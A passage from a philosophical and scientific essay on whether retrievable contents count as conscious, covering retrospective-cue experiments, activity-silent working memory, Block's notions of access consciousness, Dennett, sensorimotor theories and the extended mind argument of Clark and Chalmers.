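This weakens an argument for the workspace view. Dehaene and colleagues cite change blindness as evidence that people overestimate how much they see, since viewers who claim to see a whole scene fail to notice when an important part of it changes. But if the second display overwrites the memory of the first, viewers may miss a change because they no longer remember the old detail. Missing the change is then poor evidence that they never saw the detail, though it isn't evidence that they did. Dehaene and colleagues say that the brain processes the whole scene preconsciously, so their view also implies that a well-timed cue should retrieve any part of it.

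### Cues that follow a faint target

Sperling's viewers said they had seen the letters. Other experiments use targets so faint that people often say they saw nothing, and test whether a late cue can change that.

*Cueing Attention after the Stimulus Is Gone Can Retrospectively Trigger Conscious Perception* (Sergent, Wyart and colleagues, 2013) reports the best-known experiment. A faint striped patch appeared for 50 milliseconds inside one of two black rings, to the left or right of where the viewer was looking. Between 100 and 400 milliseconds after the patch had gone, one ring dimmed briefly, drawing attention to its side. Either ring was equally likely to dim, wherever the patch had been. Viewers then judged which way the stripes tilted and rated how visible the patch had been. They judged the tilt more accurately and gave higher visibility ratings when the dimmed ring was the one that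 had contained the patch.

The timing matters because theories disagree about when the brain determines whether a stimulus is conscious. Rimsky-Robert, Stormer and colleagues (2019) describe two views in *Retrospective auditory cues can improve detection of near-threshold visual targets*. On the first, feedback within the sensory areas is enough for experience, so the first 100 to 150 milliseconds determine whether a stimulus is conscious, and attention affects only what people can report. On the second, experience requires a wider transfer of information, so a later event could still make the difference. Higher visibility ratings after a cue at 400 milliseconds fit the second view more naturally. A defender of the first view can reply that viewers saw the patch at once but would have forgotten it without the cue. The ratings cannot rule this out because viewers gave them after the cue.

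Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, looked more closely at what the cue improves. Viewers reproduced the orientation of the stripes, and a statistical model separated guesses, which scatter over all orientations, from informed answers, which cluster around the correct one. A late cue mainly reduced the proportion of guesses. Thibault and colleagues conclude that the cue makes people consciously perceive the patch more often, rather than sharpening their memory of it. The result is good evidence against sharpening but weaker evidence against forgetting, because a memory that disappears completely unless refreshed would also leave people guessing.

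Another possible explanation is that the dimming ring directly affected the visibility of the patch. Xia, Morimoto and Noguchi (2016), in *Retrospective triggering of conscious perception by an interstimulus interaction*, tested this by keeping the patch and the ring in one place throughout a session, so that the 28 viewers could always attend there and the cue would not need to redirect their attention. Without a cue, viewers judged the tilt correctly on 57.3 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 50. When the ring dimmed after the patch, they were correct on 59.3 to 63.7 per cent, depending on the delay. In a second experiment, viewers were correct on 68.4 per cent of trials with a ring and 62.5 per cent with a pattern of dots, although they could have used either to tell when the patch had appeared. Xia and colleagues conclude that an interaction between the patch and the ring is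 enough to produce the effect.

Xia and colleagues also found a problem with the visibility ratings. Average ratings rose from 1.36 to about 2.04 on a four-point scale when there was a late cue, but this rise was almost uncorrelated with the rise in accuracy. They suspect that seeing one obvious event made viewers more willing to say they had seen the faint one. The 2013 experiment is less vulnerable to such a bias, because a ring dimmed on both kinds of trial that it compared. However, it does not control for the interaction between shapes, because the dimming ring surrounded the patch on only one kind of trial.

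Sounds avoid that difficulty because they have no shape to combine with the patch. *Retro-cue alerting effects on conscious perception across different levels of target visibility* (Rodríguez-San Esteban, Capizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2019 study by Rimsky-Robert and colleagues, sounds improved the detection of faint visual targets when they came 150 milliseconds after the target, but had little or no effect at 450 milliseconds. *Retrospective Cueing Mediates Flexible Conscious Access to Past Spoken Words* (Garnier-Allain, Pressnitzer and Sergent, 2023) tested hearing alone. Participants heard a different stream of sound in each ear and sorted the words in one stream by meaning. If they missed a word in the other stream, a cue after the word could still make them aware of it, much as the woman recovered her colleague's question. The interaction that Xia and colleagues found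 probably accounts for part of the effect with rings, but it can't explain these results.

Rodríguez-San Esteban and colleagues also note that whenever a late cue had made people aware of a faint target in earlier studies, some information about location was involved. They knew of no study in which a late tone that only alerted people, without indicating a location, had done so. If this pattern holds, a late cue works by directing the brain to a location, much as a query does.

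Recent work on late cues has used written words. If broadcast makes a content conscious, people should in principle be able to become conscious of an abstract content, such as which word they saw, without the visual detail that first carried it. In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace is gone* (2026), Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues claim to have found such a case. It would be hard to explain on a theory that places experience in early visual activity, unless the theory's defenders call the result a memory of the word rather than a perception.

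These experiments also make the boundary between subliminal and preconscious less clear. Dehaene and colleagues count an attended stimulus at the threshold as subliminal when the person misses it, and a stimulus as preconscious when it would become conscious if attention shifted to it. Yet a late cue can bring some faint targets to consciousness. Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues (2024), in *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception*, found that people relied more on late cues as the target became less visible. Whether someone can retrieve a content seems to depend on the cues she gets as well as on the strength of the content.

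### Remembering the place of an unseen target

Preconscious contents in a sensory buffer might be faintly broadcast all along, since neurons in the buffer are still active. But some memories may involve no continuing neural activity.

Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, flashed a small square at one of 20 positions on a screen and followed it with a mask. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, 17 participants had to say where the square had been, guessing if necessary, and then rate how clearly they had seen it. When they had seen it at least dimly, they chose the exact position 69.1 per cent of the time. When they gave the lowest rating, "not seen", they still chose it 22.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 5 per cent expected from guessing. For "not seen" trials with a four-second delay, the figure was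 21.1 per cent.

If we assume that on each unseen trial a participant either had the position stored or guessed at random, we can estimate how often she had it. Let s be the proportion of trials with a stored position. Then:

s + (1 − s) × 0.05 = 0.224

This gives s ≈ 0.18, so the brain had kept a usable record of the position on nearly one unseen trial in five. (The real memories were probably less all-or-nothing, since many wrong answers were close to the right position.)

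In a second experiment, participants also had to remember either one digit or five. They chose the exact position on 25.6 per cent of trials with unseen squares, and a four-second delay did not reduce the rate of correct answers. Remembering five digits made their answers less precise for unseen squares but not for seen ones. So the unconscious memory was not wholly separate from the conscious one.

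These results would be uninteresting if participants had seen some squares and wrongly rated them as unseen, or if they had guessed early and consciously remembered the guess. To test these explanations, Trübutschek and colleagues recorded the brain's magnetic fields. When participants had seen the square, certain brain rhythms weakened and stayed weak throughout the delay. The researchers found no such change on unseen trials, even those with a correct answer. They could read the position a participant eventually chose from brain activity during the delay if the participant had seen the square, but otherwise only around the time of the response. An early guess held in mind should have been detectable sooner. The comparisons for unseen trials with correct answers are noisy, and Trübutschek and colleagues do not treat them as final, but both explanations now look unlikely.

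For roughly the first half second, the recordings contained information about the position of an unseen square, but after that the analysis could detect none. Trübutschek and colleagues propose that the memory was activity-silent, adapting a model that Mongillo and colleagues published in 2008. In this model, when the neurons that represent a position fire, the connections between them become stronger for a few seconds. The neurons can then stop firing, and if a general signal later reaches the whole population, the group with the strengthened connections responds most and the representation of the position becomes active again.

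In the simulations, this strengthening faded with a time constant of four seconds, and the general signal came after a three-second delay. With a weak mask, the group of neurons occasionally reactivated itself during the delay, as the brain seemed to do with seen squares. With a strong mask, the group stayed silent until the signal arrived. At a mask strength near the boundary, random noise determined whether the group reactivated or stayed silent, and 4,000 simulated trials split almost evenly between the two outcomes.

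Some independent support for silent storage comes from experiments cited by Trübutschek and colleagues, in which an irrelevant image or a magnetic pulse to the head made a stored content readable again partway through a delay. But "silent" here means that the instruments detected nothing, and sensors outside the skull could miss weak activity in a small group of neurons.

If the model is right, this is a very pure form of retrieval on demand, because the record does nothing until a signal reaches it. Unlike the late cues for faint targets, the model's signal needn't specify a position, but the model has only one recent position to recover. If several were stored, a signal that didn't specify a position could not pick out the one needed.

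By the time participants gave their ratings, they had already used the stored position to choose an answer, yet they still said that they had not seen the square. They were presumably conscious of the position they chose, but as a guess. So a content can be retrieved and used without the person becoming conscious of having perceived it, which is a problem for the view that retrieval alone makes a content conscious.

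The results are less of a problem for workspace theory than they might seem. Dehaene and Naccache say that a person needs conscious access to keep an *active* representation across a delay. In conditioning, for example, they say that learning to associate two stimuli requires conscious access once the gap between them reaches a second or two. A silent memory isn't active, so one that lasts four seconds doesn't contradict their claim.

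Even when the square was seen, information about its position came and went in the recordings during the delay. The woman who "holds in mind" that the meeting is now at four may therefore be retrieving the fact every so often rather than broadcasting it continuously. If so, the original question arises again over shorter intervals, since we would need to know whether she is conscious of the fact when she can retrieve it but is not broadcasting it.

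### Whether experience exceeds access

Block's 2007 argument for experience without access relies mainly on experiments like Sperling's and Landman's. Viewers say they saw all the letters, and partial report confirms that they had detailed information about most of them. Yet they can name only about as many as working memory holds. Block explains this by proposing that they experienced nearly all the letters in detail, but only a few could enter the smaller system that serves report. On this reading, the uncued letters were conscious but never broadcast.

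Workspace theorists accept the same results and say that the uncued letters were preconscious. On their account, viewers experienced a grid of letters and the identities of a few. According to Dehaene and colleagues, viewers have the impression of having seen everything because they know they can get conscious information from any place by turning their attention to it. This is sometimes called the refrigerator light illusion, after someone who thinks the light is always on because it is on whenever she opens the door.

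People may be wrong to think they constantly experience things they aren't attending to, but it would also be a mistake to conclude that they never do. Schwitzgebel points out that people who deny having constant background experiences may fail to notice or remember them. You may have felt your feet in your shoes two minutes ago even if you can't remember how they felt. He thinks introspection can't easily settle the matter, because checking for an experience may produce it.

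The philosopher Ian Phillips has raised a different objection to Block's use of Sperling. Block assumes that viewers had already experienced the letters when the tone sounded, and that the tone only selected which part of that experience they would report. But later events can affect how an earlier one looks. If the tone helped determine how viewers experienced the cued row, a detailed experience of that row is no evidence of an equally detailed experience of the others. Phillips needs to assume only that an experience can take a little while to settle, not that the workspace makes contents conscious.

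The late-cue experiments make this objection more credible, since cues up to 400 milliseconds after a faint patch changed how visible people said it was. Sperling's most effective tones came well within that time. The objection is less convincing for Landman's rectangles, where a cue worked more than a second after the display had gone, because their appearance seems unlikely to remain unsettled for so long. For that result, the workspace theorist has a simpler alternative to Block's view, that the cue lets the viewer retrieve a detail from memory whether or not she had experienced it.

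Measuring ignition without asking for reports would not settle the dispute. Dehaene and Naccache cite a 2021 study by Sergent and colleagues for the two groups of brain responses at threshold. According to its title, this signature of conscious processing is independent of report. If so, ignition is not merely a product of preparing to answer. But that would not tell us whether people experience contents that fail to ignite, because researchers identified ignition as a mark of consciousness by comparing stimuli that people reported with stimuli they denied seeing. Block claims that this comparison leaves out experiences nobody can report.

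People's own descriptions deserve some weight in the meantime, and they differ between the experiments. Sperling's viewers said they had seen the letters, so they probably had some experience of the uncued rows, though perhaps not of each letter's identity. People who missed the faint patches and masked squares said they had seen nothing. Block's evidence gives little reason to reject these reports, because it also depends on trusting viewers, in this case those who say they saw more than they could name.

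Block and Lamme also agree with workspace theorists that being able to recall a content is not enough to make it conscious. You can probably recall the name of your first school, but nobody in this dispute thinks you were experiencing it a minute ago just because you could have recalled it. When Block and Lamme credit people with experiences they have not accessed, they point to sensory activity at the time, and there was no such activity for the school's name.

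## Philosophical accounts on which being ready for use is enough

The stored-belief objection is a problem for any theory on which being ready for use is enough for consciousness. You know your childhood address, and at any time in the last hour you could have said it aloud, written it on a form or used it to work out how far you walked to school. Yet you were not conscious of it a minute ago. If a content is conscious whenever it is available for such uses, you should have been conscious of the address for the whole hour, along with the seven times table and your cousins' names.

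Philosophers would say that you had a disposition to use the address. A disposition is a fact about what a thing would do under certain conditions, and it can last for years without being triggered. A glass in a cupboard is fragile the whole time, even if it never breaks. An occurrence, such as the glass breaking, happens at a particular time. Dispositions usually have a ground, which for fragility is the structure of the glass.

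For a content and a consumer at a given moment, we can distinguish three conditions:

- *Retrievable*: the consumer would receive the content if it issued a suitable query.
- *Delivered*: the consumer has received the content.
- *In use*: the consumer is reasoning with the content, acting on it, reporting it or remembering it.

Being retrievable is a disposition, whereas delivery and use are events. But delivery creates a new disposition, because a consumer that has received a content may be ready to use it without having used it yet. In the example of the office meeting that has moved, a colleague who has heard the announcement is ready to use the new time. A colleague who could open the file is also ready, but in a weaker sense. Philosophers who say that a conscious content is "available" or "poised" may mean either kind of readiness.

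### Block's change of wording

Under Block's 1995 definition, a content is access conscious if it is poised for use in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He did not treat the control of speech as necessary, because he wanted to allow for access-conscious states in animals without language, such as chimps. By "poised" he meant ready and waiting, or on the verge. Stoljar, who wants to keep the word, shows what it adds with the example of a Tintin book on the floor beside him. Because he sees the book, he is disposed to reach for it if he wants it and to say that it is there if asked, but merely seeing it does not put him on the verge of reaching for it. Almost every perception, belief or intention brings dispositions like these, so if they were enough, almost every such state would be access conscious.

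Block gives a different definition in *Concepts of Consciousness*, where a representation is now access conscious if it is "broadcast for free use in reasoning" and for direct rational control of action, including reporting. The word "rational" excludes blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can guess correctly about things they say they cannot see.

The two wordings are easy to confuse because *Concepts of Consciousness* (2002) is an abridged and revised version of the 1995 paper. A writer who takes the definition from the revision and the date from the original will credit Block with requiring broadcast in 1995, when he required only that content be poised for use. Stoljar dates the change to 1997. In an interview with Neil Manson, Block used a third wording, "poised for global control", which combines "poised" from his original definition with "global control" from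 Chalmers's suggestion, "directly available for global control". Block objected to that suggestion because even a slug has contents available to control whatever resources it has.

Neuroscientists use both ideas too. In their 2026 commentary, Dehaene and Naccache describe contents that a language model is "poised to report on, should it be asked", and later compare the same contents to those that the brain broadcasts. Researchers at Anthropic had identified these contents by the model's disposition to report them, and then found that many circuits in the model read them. This finding was about one model, and in general a content can be poised for report without having been broadcast.

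Block changed his definition because experience is an occurrence, such as a toothache happening now. He wanted a notion of access that would match experience as closely as an account of information processing can. Anthony Atkinson and Martin Davies had pointed out that if access is a disposition, experience might be its ground. You would then be ready to report the pain in your leg because the pain is conscious, and the two kinds of consciousness would be more closely related than Block had suggested.

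Tyler Burge made a stronger objection. Someone may be picturing a rainy night in Salisbury while her mind is working on a philosophical problem. Her philosophical thoughts may be fully available for reasoning and could become conscious at any moment, but until they do, she is not conscious of them in any ordinary sense. Block had offered his three conditions as jointly sufficient, so one such case would refute the definition.

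Stoljar doubts that the new wording avoids this objection. "For free use" still describes what consumers could do with a content, and he sees no reason why the thinker's brain couldn't be broadcasting her philosophical thoughts while she pictures Salisbury. Block might reply that some system must actually be using the content. But people sometimes work on a problem for weeks before the solution suddenly comes to them, so some system must be using their unconscious thoughts too.

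This argument makes the requirements for broadcast too weak. One process can use a thought for weeks without the thought reaching most of the others. On workspace theory, the philosophical thoughts would not reach them because the picture of Salisbury already occupies a channel with very little room. Stoljar could fairly reply that this is an empirical claim about human minds, whereas he wants a definition.

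Stoljar's own definition adds attention to the poise requirement. A state is access conscious if the person is poised to use it because she is attending to its content. Attention makes her more likely to do what seeing or believing something already disposed her to do, and with enough attention she is poised to do it. Burge's thinker is not attending to philosophy, so her philosophical thoughts do not qualify. This definition therefore makes readiness depend on current attention. Christopher Mole has argued that consciousness can occur without attention, using William James's description of a state in which the eyes are fixed on nothing and attention is dispersed. A person in that state is surely having some experience. Stoljar replies that she may have phenomenal consciousness without access consciousness. This reply is consistent, but it means that his definition does not tell us which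 states are experiences.

### Narrow and broad accessibility

In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh*, Block (2007) distinguishes two senses of "accessible". Dehaene and Naccache had divided the information in the nervous system into what can never enter the workspace, what could enter it with attention, and what is in it now. In the narrow sense, only what is in the workspace now is accessible, while the broad sense also includes what attention could bring in. In the office example, the new meeting time is accessible in the broad sense as soon as it is in the file, and in the narrow sense once the organiser has announced it.

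Even narrow accessibility is partly dispositional. The perceptual systems have actually sent the content to the workspace, but consumers need only be able to use it from there without further processing. Block holds that the information in blindsight isn't accessible in this narrow sense, because a patient has to make a guess before he can use what his visual system has registered.

Block thinks the broad sense includes too much to serve as a condition of experience, because attention can also strengthen representations that everyone agrees are unconscious. He cites experiments by Marisa Carrasco, who showed people two striped patches and asked about the tilt of whichever had the higher contrast. Just before the patches appeared, a dot that people had been told to ignore drew their attention to one side. The patch on that side looked higher in contrast than it otherwise would have. According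 to Block, the effect can be large enough to lift a stimulus above the threshold of perception. A patch too faint to see would then be accessible in the broad sense. He allows that someone could define an intermediate sense, but the challenge would be to do so without drawing the line just to suit the theory.

The broad sense also fails to distinguish between being able to reach *each* of several contents and being able to reach *all* of them together. Sperling's viewers could retrieve any one row of letters but not all three. Similarly, you can recall any of several thousand facts, although Block puts the capacity of the workspace at about four items. If being individually retrievable made a content conscious, you would be conscious of thousands of facts at once. A theory that instead requires the contents to be available together needs a limit on capacity, which would most naturally come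 from the workspace or something like it.

### Metzinger and Carruthers

Some theories speak of availability but restrict it to contents in a particular state or place. In *Being No One* (2003), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger lists constraints that a representation can satisfy, and the more it satisfies, the stronger the case for calling it conscious. One is global availability, which requires that a person be able to attend to the content, think about it and use it to control her actions. Metzinger applies this constraint to information currently active in the system. Another constraint is that the content must appear as part of the experienced present.

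Because Metzinger separates the three uses, he can describe contents that are available for some of them but not others. The philosopher Diana Raffman pointed out that people can distinguish two very similar shades of red side by side but cannot tell later which one they saw. The exact shade is available for attention and for pointing, but hardly at all for later thought. Metzinger counts such shades as part of experience, so he does not require every kind of availability in every case. His wording also leaves open whether an active content must be sent to the processes that could use it or only be within their reach.

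Peter Carruthers defended a more explicitly dispositional theory in *Phenomenal Consciousness* (2000). It is one of the higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious because the person represents herself as being in it. David Rosenthal, the best-known defender of such theories, requires an actual thought about the state. Carruthers objected that we could hardly have a separate thought about every detail we see when we glance at a busy street. On his theory, a perception is conscious if it is in a short-term store from which it is available to the mind-reading system, the capacity we use to attribute mental states to ourselves and others. The system need not form any thought about it.

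The obvious objection is that a mere disposition can't explain an occurrent feeling. Red looks a certain way to you now, and it is hard to see how a thought you would have in other circumstances could explain that. Similarly, the fact that salt would dissolve in water doesn't change how it tastes in a dry jar.

Carruthers replied with consumer semantics, a theory on which a mental state's content depends partly on what the systems that use it can do with it. The mind-reading system can use a perception of red to judge that something *seems* red. Carruthers argued that the perception therefore already represents both the red surface and the seeming, even if the judgement is never made, and that this second content makes the perception feel like something. Similarly, a ten-pound note in a drawer is worth ten pounds today because of what shops would give for it.

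The reply shows that a disposition can help determine what is true of a state now, but it is less clear that the extra content would be felt. The note's value makes no difference to anything in the drawer, and someone who finds the original objection convincing will say the same of content that depends on an unused ability. The theory also implies that if a person lost her mind-reading system, red would stop looking any way to her, even if everything in her visual system stayed the same. Carruthers accepted comparable conclusions about most animals. He later gave up the theory for a version of the global workspace account, defended in *Human and Animal Minds* (2019).

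### Dennett's fame in the brain

On Dennett's view, a content must have influence to be conscious, so even delivery is not enough. *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* (Dennett, 2001) compares consciousness to fame. But fame requires other people to know about you, and brain processes can't know about one another in that sense, so Dennett also describes consciousness as political influence, or "clout". Contents compete to control what a person does, and the most influential one dominates until another displaces it. The dominant content doesn't have to move to a special place in the brain.

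Dennett uses a story about a novelist, Jim, to explain why potential influence is not enough. By Tuesday, some influential readers have admired Jim's first novel, a magazine has prepared a cover with his picture, and a television programme has booked him. On Wednesday an earthquake destroys San Francisco, and for a month people think of nothing else. Jim has all the dispositions that normally lead to fame, but he does not become famous. Dennett says that consciousness, like fame, requires "some actualization of the potential".

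It is therefore misleading to group Dennett with philosophers who think readiness is enough, although some of his wording suggests that view. He says that global accessibility *is* consciousness rather than its cause, and that a content need only be active long enough to become available to a variety of processes. These remarks fit the story about Jim only if becoming available already counts as one of the effects. Dennett doesn't say how many further effects a content needs.

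On his view, whether a content was conscious at a given moment also depends partly on later events. Suppose a driver's eyes register the headlights of a lorry, and a tenth of a second later a collision knocks her out, before she can react or form a memory. Dennett would deny that there is any fact about whether she saw the lights beyond the effects they had on her, just as no hidden glow made Jim famous on Tuesday. Many people would say that she either saw them or did not. The example does not refute Dennett, but someone who is sure that the driver may have had a brief experience will not accept his theory.

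The opposite case, in which a content has wide effects without being conscious, may cause him more trouble. Schwitzgebel gives the example of a speaker whose goal of impressing her colleagues may affect her whole talk without being in her mind from moment to moment. A theorist could answer that a conscious content must also be open to introspection. But Schwitzgebel argues that if introspection and the other effects turn out not to occur together, the theorist must either accept conscious states that nobody can introspect or define the workspace by introspection, which would make the theory a higher-order one.

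Dennett's account requires a content to spread but specifies little about how. A novel can become famous because a broadcaster recommends it to everyone, or because many readers ask for it in shops. Similarly, if one process after another retrieved a content from a store and acted on it, the content could eventually have as much influence as one the brain had broadcast. So the distinction between broadcast and retrieval would matter to Dennett only because it affects how quickly and widely a content gains influence.

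### The world as an outside memory

Vision provides the best case for thinking that retrieval can be enough. We see fine detail only near the centre of our gaze, yet a room seems detailed all over. The psychologist Kevin O'Regan argued in a 1992 paper that the brain does not need to build up a complete picture from successive glances to explain this, because the world can serve as an "outside memory". The details stay where they are, and we retrieve them by moving our eyes whenever we want them.

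The philosopher Alva Noë developed this idea with O'Regan and then in *Action in Perception* (2004), where he compares seeing to reading a newspaper on its website. The whole paper seems to be on your computer, although the computer fetches each page only when you ask for it. Likewise, unseen detail seems present because we know how to reach it and can do so at will. In the terms used here, the scene is a store and eye movements are queries. Peripheral vision supplies a cue by giving us a rough idea of where to look.

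Change blindness is the main evidence. In one version that Block describes, viewers see a photograph, then a blank screen, then the photograph again with one object altered, and the sequence repeats. People often fail to notice the difference even after 50 repetitions, and even when the altered object fills much of the picture. The changes they miss are in things they weren't attending to. If their brains held a detailed copy of the first picture and compared it with the second, the task should be easy.

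The blank screen is essential because a change normally produces a flicker that attracts the eye. O'Regan, Ronald Rensink and James Clark found in 1999 that viewers also miss large changes when small splashes appear in the picture at the same moment without covering the change. The flicker is like the office message "the schedule has changed, see the file", which announces a change without giving the new content. When experimenters hide the flicker, viewers can still inspect any part of the scene but don't know which part to inspect. So even in vision, retrieval on demand works well largely because an unrequested signal alerts people when to look.

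The late cues in Landman's experiment recovered details that viewers would otherwise have missed, which weakens change blindness as evidence that people store almost nothing. Block calls the term "change blindness" a misnomer. He thinks viewers may see the altered object both times without the kind of access needed to compare the two views.

Even if O'Regan is right about storage, one might conclude either that unseen detail *seems* present because we can reach it, or that we are conscious of the detail itself because we can reach it. The refrigerator-light worry, which Schwitzgebel traces to a 1999 paper by Thomas, affects only the second conclusion, because attending to the pattern on a distant curtain may create the experience you were checking for. Carrasco's experiments give this worry some support, since they found that attention changed how things looked. Schwitzgebel adds that we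 might seem to experience many details together because we have spread our attention unusually widely, or because we perceive the gist of a scene and know that it contains details.

O'Regan and Noë can accept most of this. O'Regan holds that people see only what they are currently making use of. Noë denies that there is any general illusion, since people take the detail to be in the room, where it is, and not all in their minds at once. This leaves a plausible account on which you have an occurrent impression of a detailed room and a disposition to retrieve its details. You become conscious of a particular detail only when you retrieve it, which is close to what workspace theorists say.

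The worry does not prove that the unattended pattern was absent from experience. You could film the light in a real refrigerator by leaving a phone inside, but there is no such recording of experience. Block thinks we can still compare theories by how well they fit all the evidence. Because every instrument makes errors, astronomers measure the moon's diameter in several ways and model both the moon and the errors. Similarly, a theory on which people experience more than they access might give the best overall fit to brain recordings and behaviour. Block concedes that the comparison is imperfect, partly because nobody can yet explain why any brain activity should feel like something.

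### The childhood address

The table applies each account to the address as it was a minute ago, when you could have recalled it immediately but had not.

| Account | What it requires | Does it exclude the address? |
|---|---|---|
| Block's 1995 wording | The content is poised for use | Yes, if you were not on the verge of using it |
| Block's later wording | The content is broadcast for free use | Yes, since it was only in long-term memory |
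| Broad accessibility | Attention could bring the content into the workspace | Probably not, if searching your memory counts as attending |
| Stoljar | Attention to the content makes you poised to use it | Yes, since you were not attending to it |
| Metzinger | The content is active, globally available and part of the experienced present | Yes, since it was not active |
| Carruthers, 2000 | The content is in a short-term perceptual store, available to the mind-reading system | Yes, since it was in a different store |
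| Dennett | The content is having wide effects | Yes, since it was having few or none |
| O'Regan and Noë | For a detail to seem present, you can reach it by moving | Yes, since moving did not bring it nearer |

A variation on the case is harder for "poised" to exclude. Suppose you have phoned your bank, which always asks for your childhood address as a security question. You are on hold, ready to give the address at any moment, but you are absorbed in the music and may not be thinking of the address at all. Requiring greater readiness excluded the original case only because nothing in it had made you ready.

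Metzinger's answer depends on what your brain does while you wait. If it has already reactivated the address, then the address is both active and available, and he must rely on his other constraints to exclude it from consciousness. Activity alone could not make the address conscious, because words missed in the attentional blink also produce strong activity. Dennett's answer depends on whether the address itself is already affecting you or your readiness comes entirely from knowing what the bank will ask.

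Carruthers has to explain why availability from one store makes a content conscious when availability from another does not. Speed doesn't explain the difference, because most people can recall a familiar address about as quickly as they can find an object in a room. A better answer uses Block's phrase "without further processing". You have to search your memory with a cue before you can use the address in reasoning or speech, whereas a perception already in the short-term store needs no search. But a theory that requires contents to be usable without a search requires more than that they can be retrieved. Something must already have brought them to where the consumers can use them, which is most of what broadcast does.

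O'Regan and Noë also exclude the address, but their reason does not depend on delivery. In a 2005 paper with Erik Myin, they argued that perception differs from memory and thought in two respects. What you perceive changes when you move your body, and a sudden change in what you perceive grabs your attention. Closing your eyes hides the room but not the address, and if the council renamed your old street this afternoon, nothing would alert you. This explains well why a remembered address never seems present the way the back of the room does. But you are conscious of the address now, and moving your head still makes no difference to it. So the account needs something else to explain what changed when the address came to mind.

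## Notebooks and other memories outside the head

Someone who can't rely on remembering his old address can keep it in a notebook and find it within seconds when a bank asks for it. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that a notebook used this way can become part of its owner's mind, so that its entries count among his beliefs. Neither philosopher thinks that consciousness also extends to the notebook. Their reasons matter here because a notebook is a clear example of retrieval on demand.

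### Otto and Inga

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, as people believe many things they aren't thinking about. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the museum in his notebook, reads "53rd Street" and walks there too.

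Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. They rely on what is now called the parity principle, that something outside the head is cognitive if it does a job we would call cognitive inside the head. We explain Inga's walk by her desire to see the exhibition and her belief about the address. We could explain Otto's walk by a belief about what his notebook says, but he uses the notebook for everything, so we would have to add the same extra term to every explanation of his actions.

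Four features of the case persuade them that the notebook belongs to Otto's mind:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information in it without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

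They are unsure about the fourth, since people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. The first three already exclude a guidebook that Otto consults once and, for most people, most of the internet.

The list does not include speed. Inga's friend Lucy has a biological memory that is poorly linked to the rest of her brain, but Clark and Chalmers say she still believes whatever she can recall without a struggle. They also don't think it matters that Otto has to use his eyes. In the *Terminator* films, the robot sees the information it recalls as a display in its visual field, and this unusual way of remembering seems no reason to deny that it had the belief.

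Clark and Chalmers said little about consciousness. They allowed that experiences may depend only on what is inside the body, and found it far from plausible that consciousness extended outside the head in cases like Otto's. Their example of Twin Otto helps to explain why. He is physically identical to Otto from the skin inward, but his notebook gives the museum's address as 51st Street. If the notebook is part of the mind, the twins have different beliefs, but it is hard to see how their experiences could differ before they open their notebooks. *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness* (Vold, 2015) quotes a 2008 foreword in which Chalmers said that an argument for extended consciousness would need a pair of internal duplicates with different experiences, and that he could not construct a convincing one.

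### Direct availability

Clark and Chalmers's second condition is that the information be "directly available", by which they mean only that Otto can get it easily. Elsewhere Chalmers uses the phrase for a stricter condition, which the notebook does not meet.

In *Availability*, Chalmers (1997) proposed that a content accompanies experience when it is directly available for global control, meaning that the person can use it directly to guide a wide range of behaviour, especially deliberate behaviour. "Directly" excludes contents that she isn't conscious of but could retrieve with some work. A content she isn't using can still meet the condition, such as a drilling noise she has been ignoring.

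The case for this criterion comes from how scientists study consciousness. *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 1998) points out that nobody has a consciousness meter, so researchers must infer experience indirectly, usually from what people say or could say. With monkeys, they use trained responses such as pressing a bar. If a monkey could press one bar when a red light came on but could do nothing else with the information, we would suspect an unconscious connection. Researchers therefore bring the assumption of wide availability to their experiments, which cannot independently confirm it. Chalmers adds directness to the criterion partly to deal with blindsight.

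Directness also excludes the early stages of perception. Stimulating the visual cortex could in principle produce the usual signs of experience without using the retina, so Chalmers concludes that the retina is not what experience correlates with. The same reasoning applies to a notebook, because if a surgeon could make "53rd Street" come to mind by stimulating Otto's brain, Otto would not need to consult his notebook.

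Chalmers makes the argument explicit in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*. For an entry in the notebook to guide what Otto does, information has to travel from the page to his eye, then to the visual cortex, and then to the systems that control action. Information in the brain activity that correlates with experience has to travel only part of the last stage. The notebook entry is therefore available only indirectly, and if consciousness requires direct availability, the notebook cannot be part of the physical basis of consciousness.

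Chalmers suggests that a standing belief requires only that information be available in two steps, first to consciousness and then to control. Inga takes the first step by remembering and Otto by reading. Consciousness requires direct availability, in one step, which reading can't provide. He offers this argument mainly to explain why plausible examples of extended consciousness are so hard to find. He doesn't consider it conclusive, because an opponent can deny that consciousness requires direct availability or try to find such availability in a process that extends outside the body.

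### Speed and bandwidth

The 2008 foreword had suggested a different explanation, that consciousness needs access to information at a very high bandwidth and our links to the environment are too narrow. *Spreading the Joy?* (Clark 2009) developed this into an argument about timing. Clark takes from the philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith the idea that the body acts as a low-pass filter. Muscles and limbs have mass, so they can't pass on very rapid changes, much as walls let through the bass from a neighbour's music but block most of the treble. Some theories hold that the brain binds information into a conscious experience by synchronising distant groups of neurons to within milliseconds. If these theories are right, anything outside the body can influence experience but can't take part in producing it.

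Clark uses this to answer a fairly strong opposing argument. Noë suggested that rolling wine across the tongue may be the only biologically possible way to produce its exact flavour, in which case the wine and the tongue would be part of the physical basis of the experience. Clark can accept that nothing else would drive the brain through the right sequence of states and still treat the wine as a cause, just as a television transmitter causes the picture on a screen without being part of the set. His conclusion depends on the theories about synchrony, which is why his subtitle includes "probably". He also limits it to ordinary people "circa 2009", because a fast enough interface between brains and machines might change the result.

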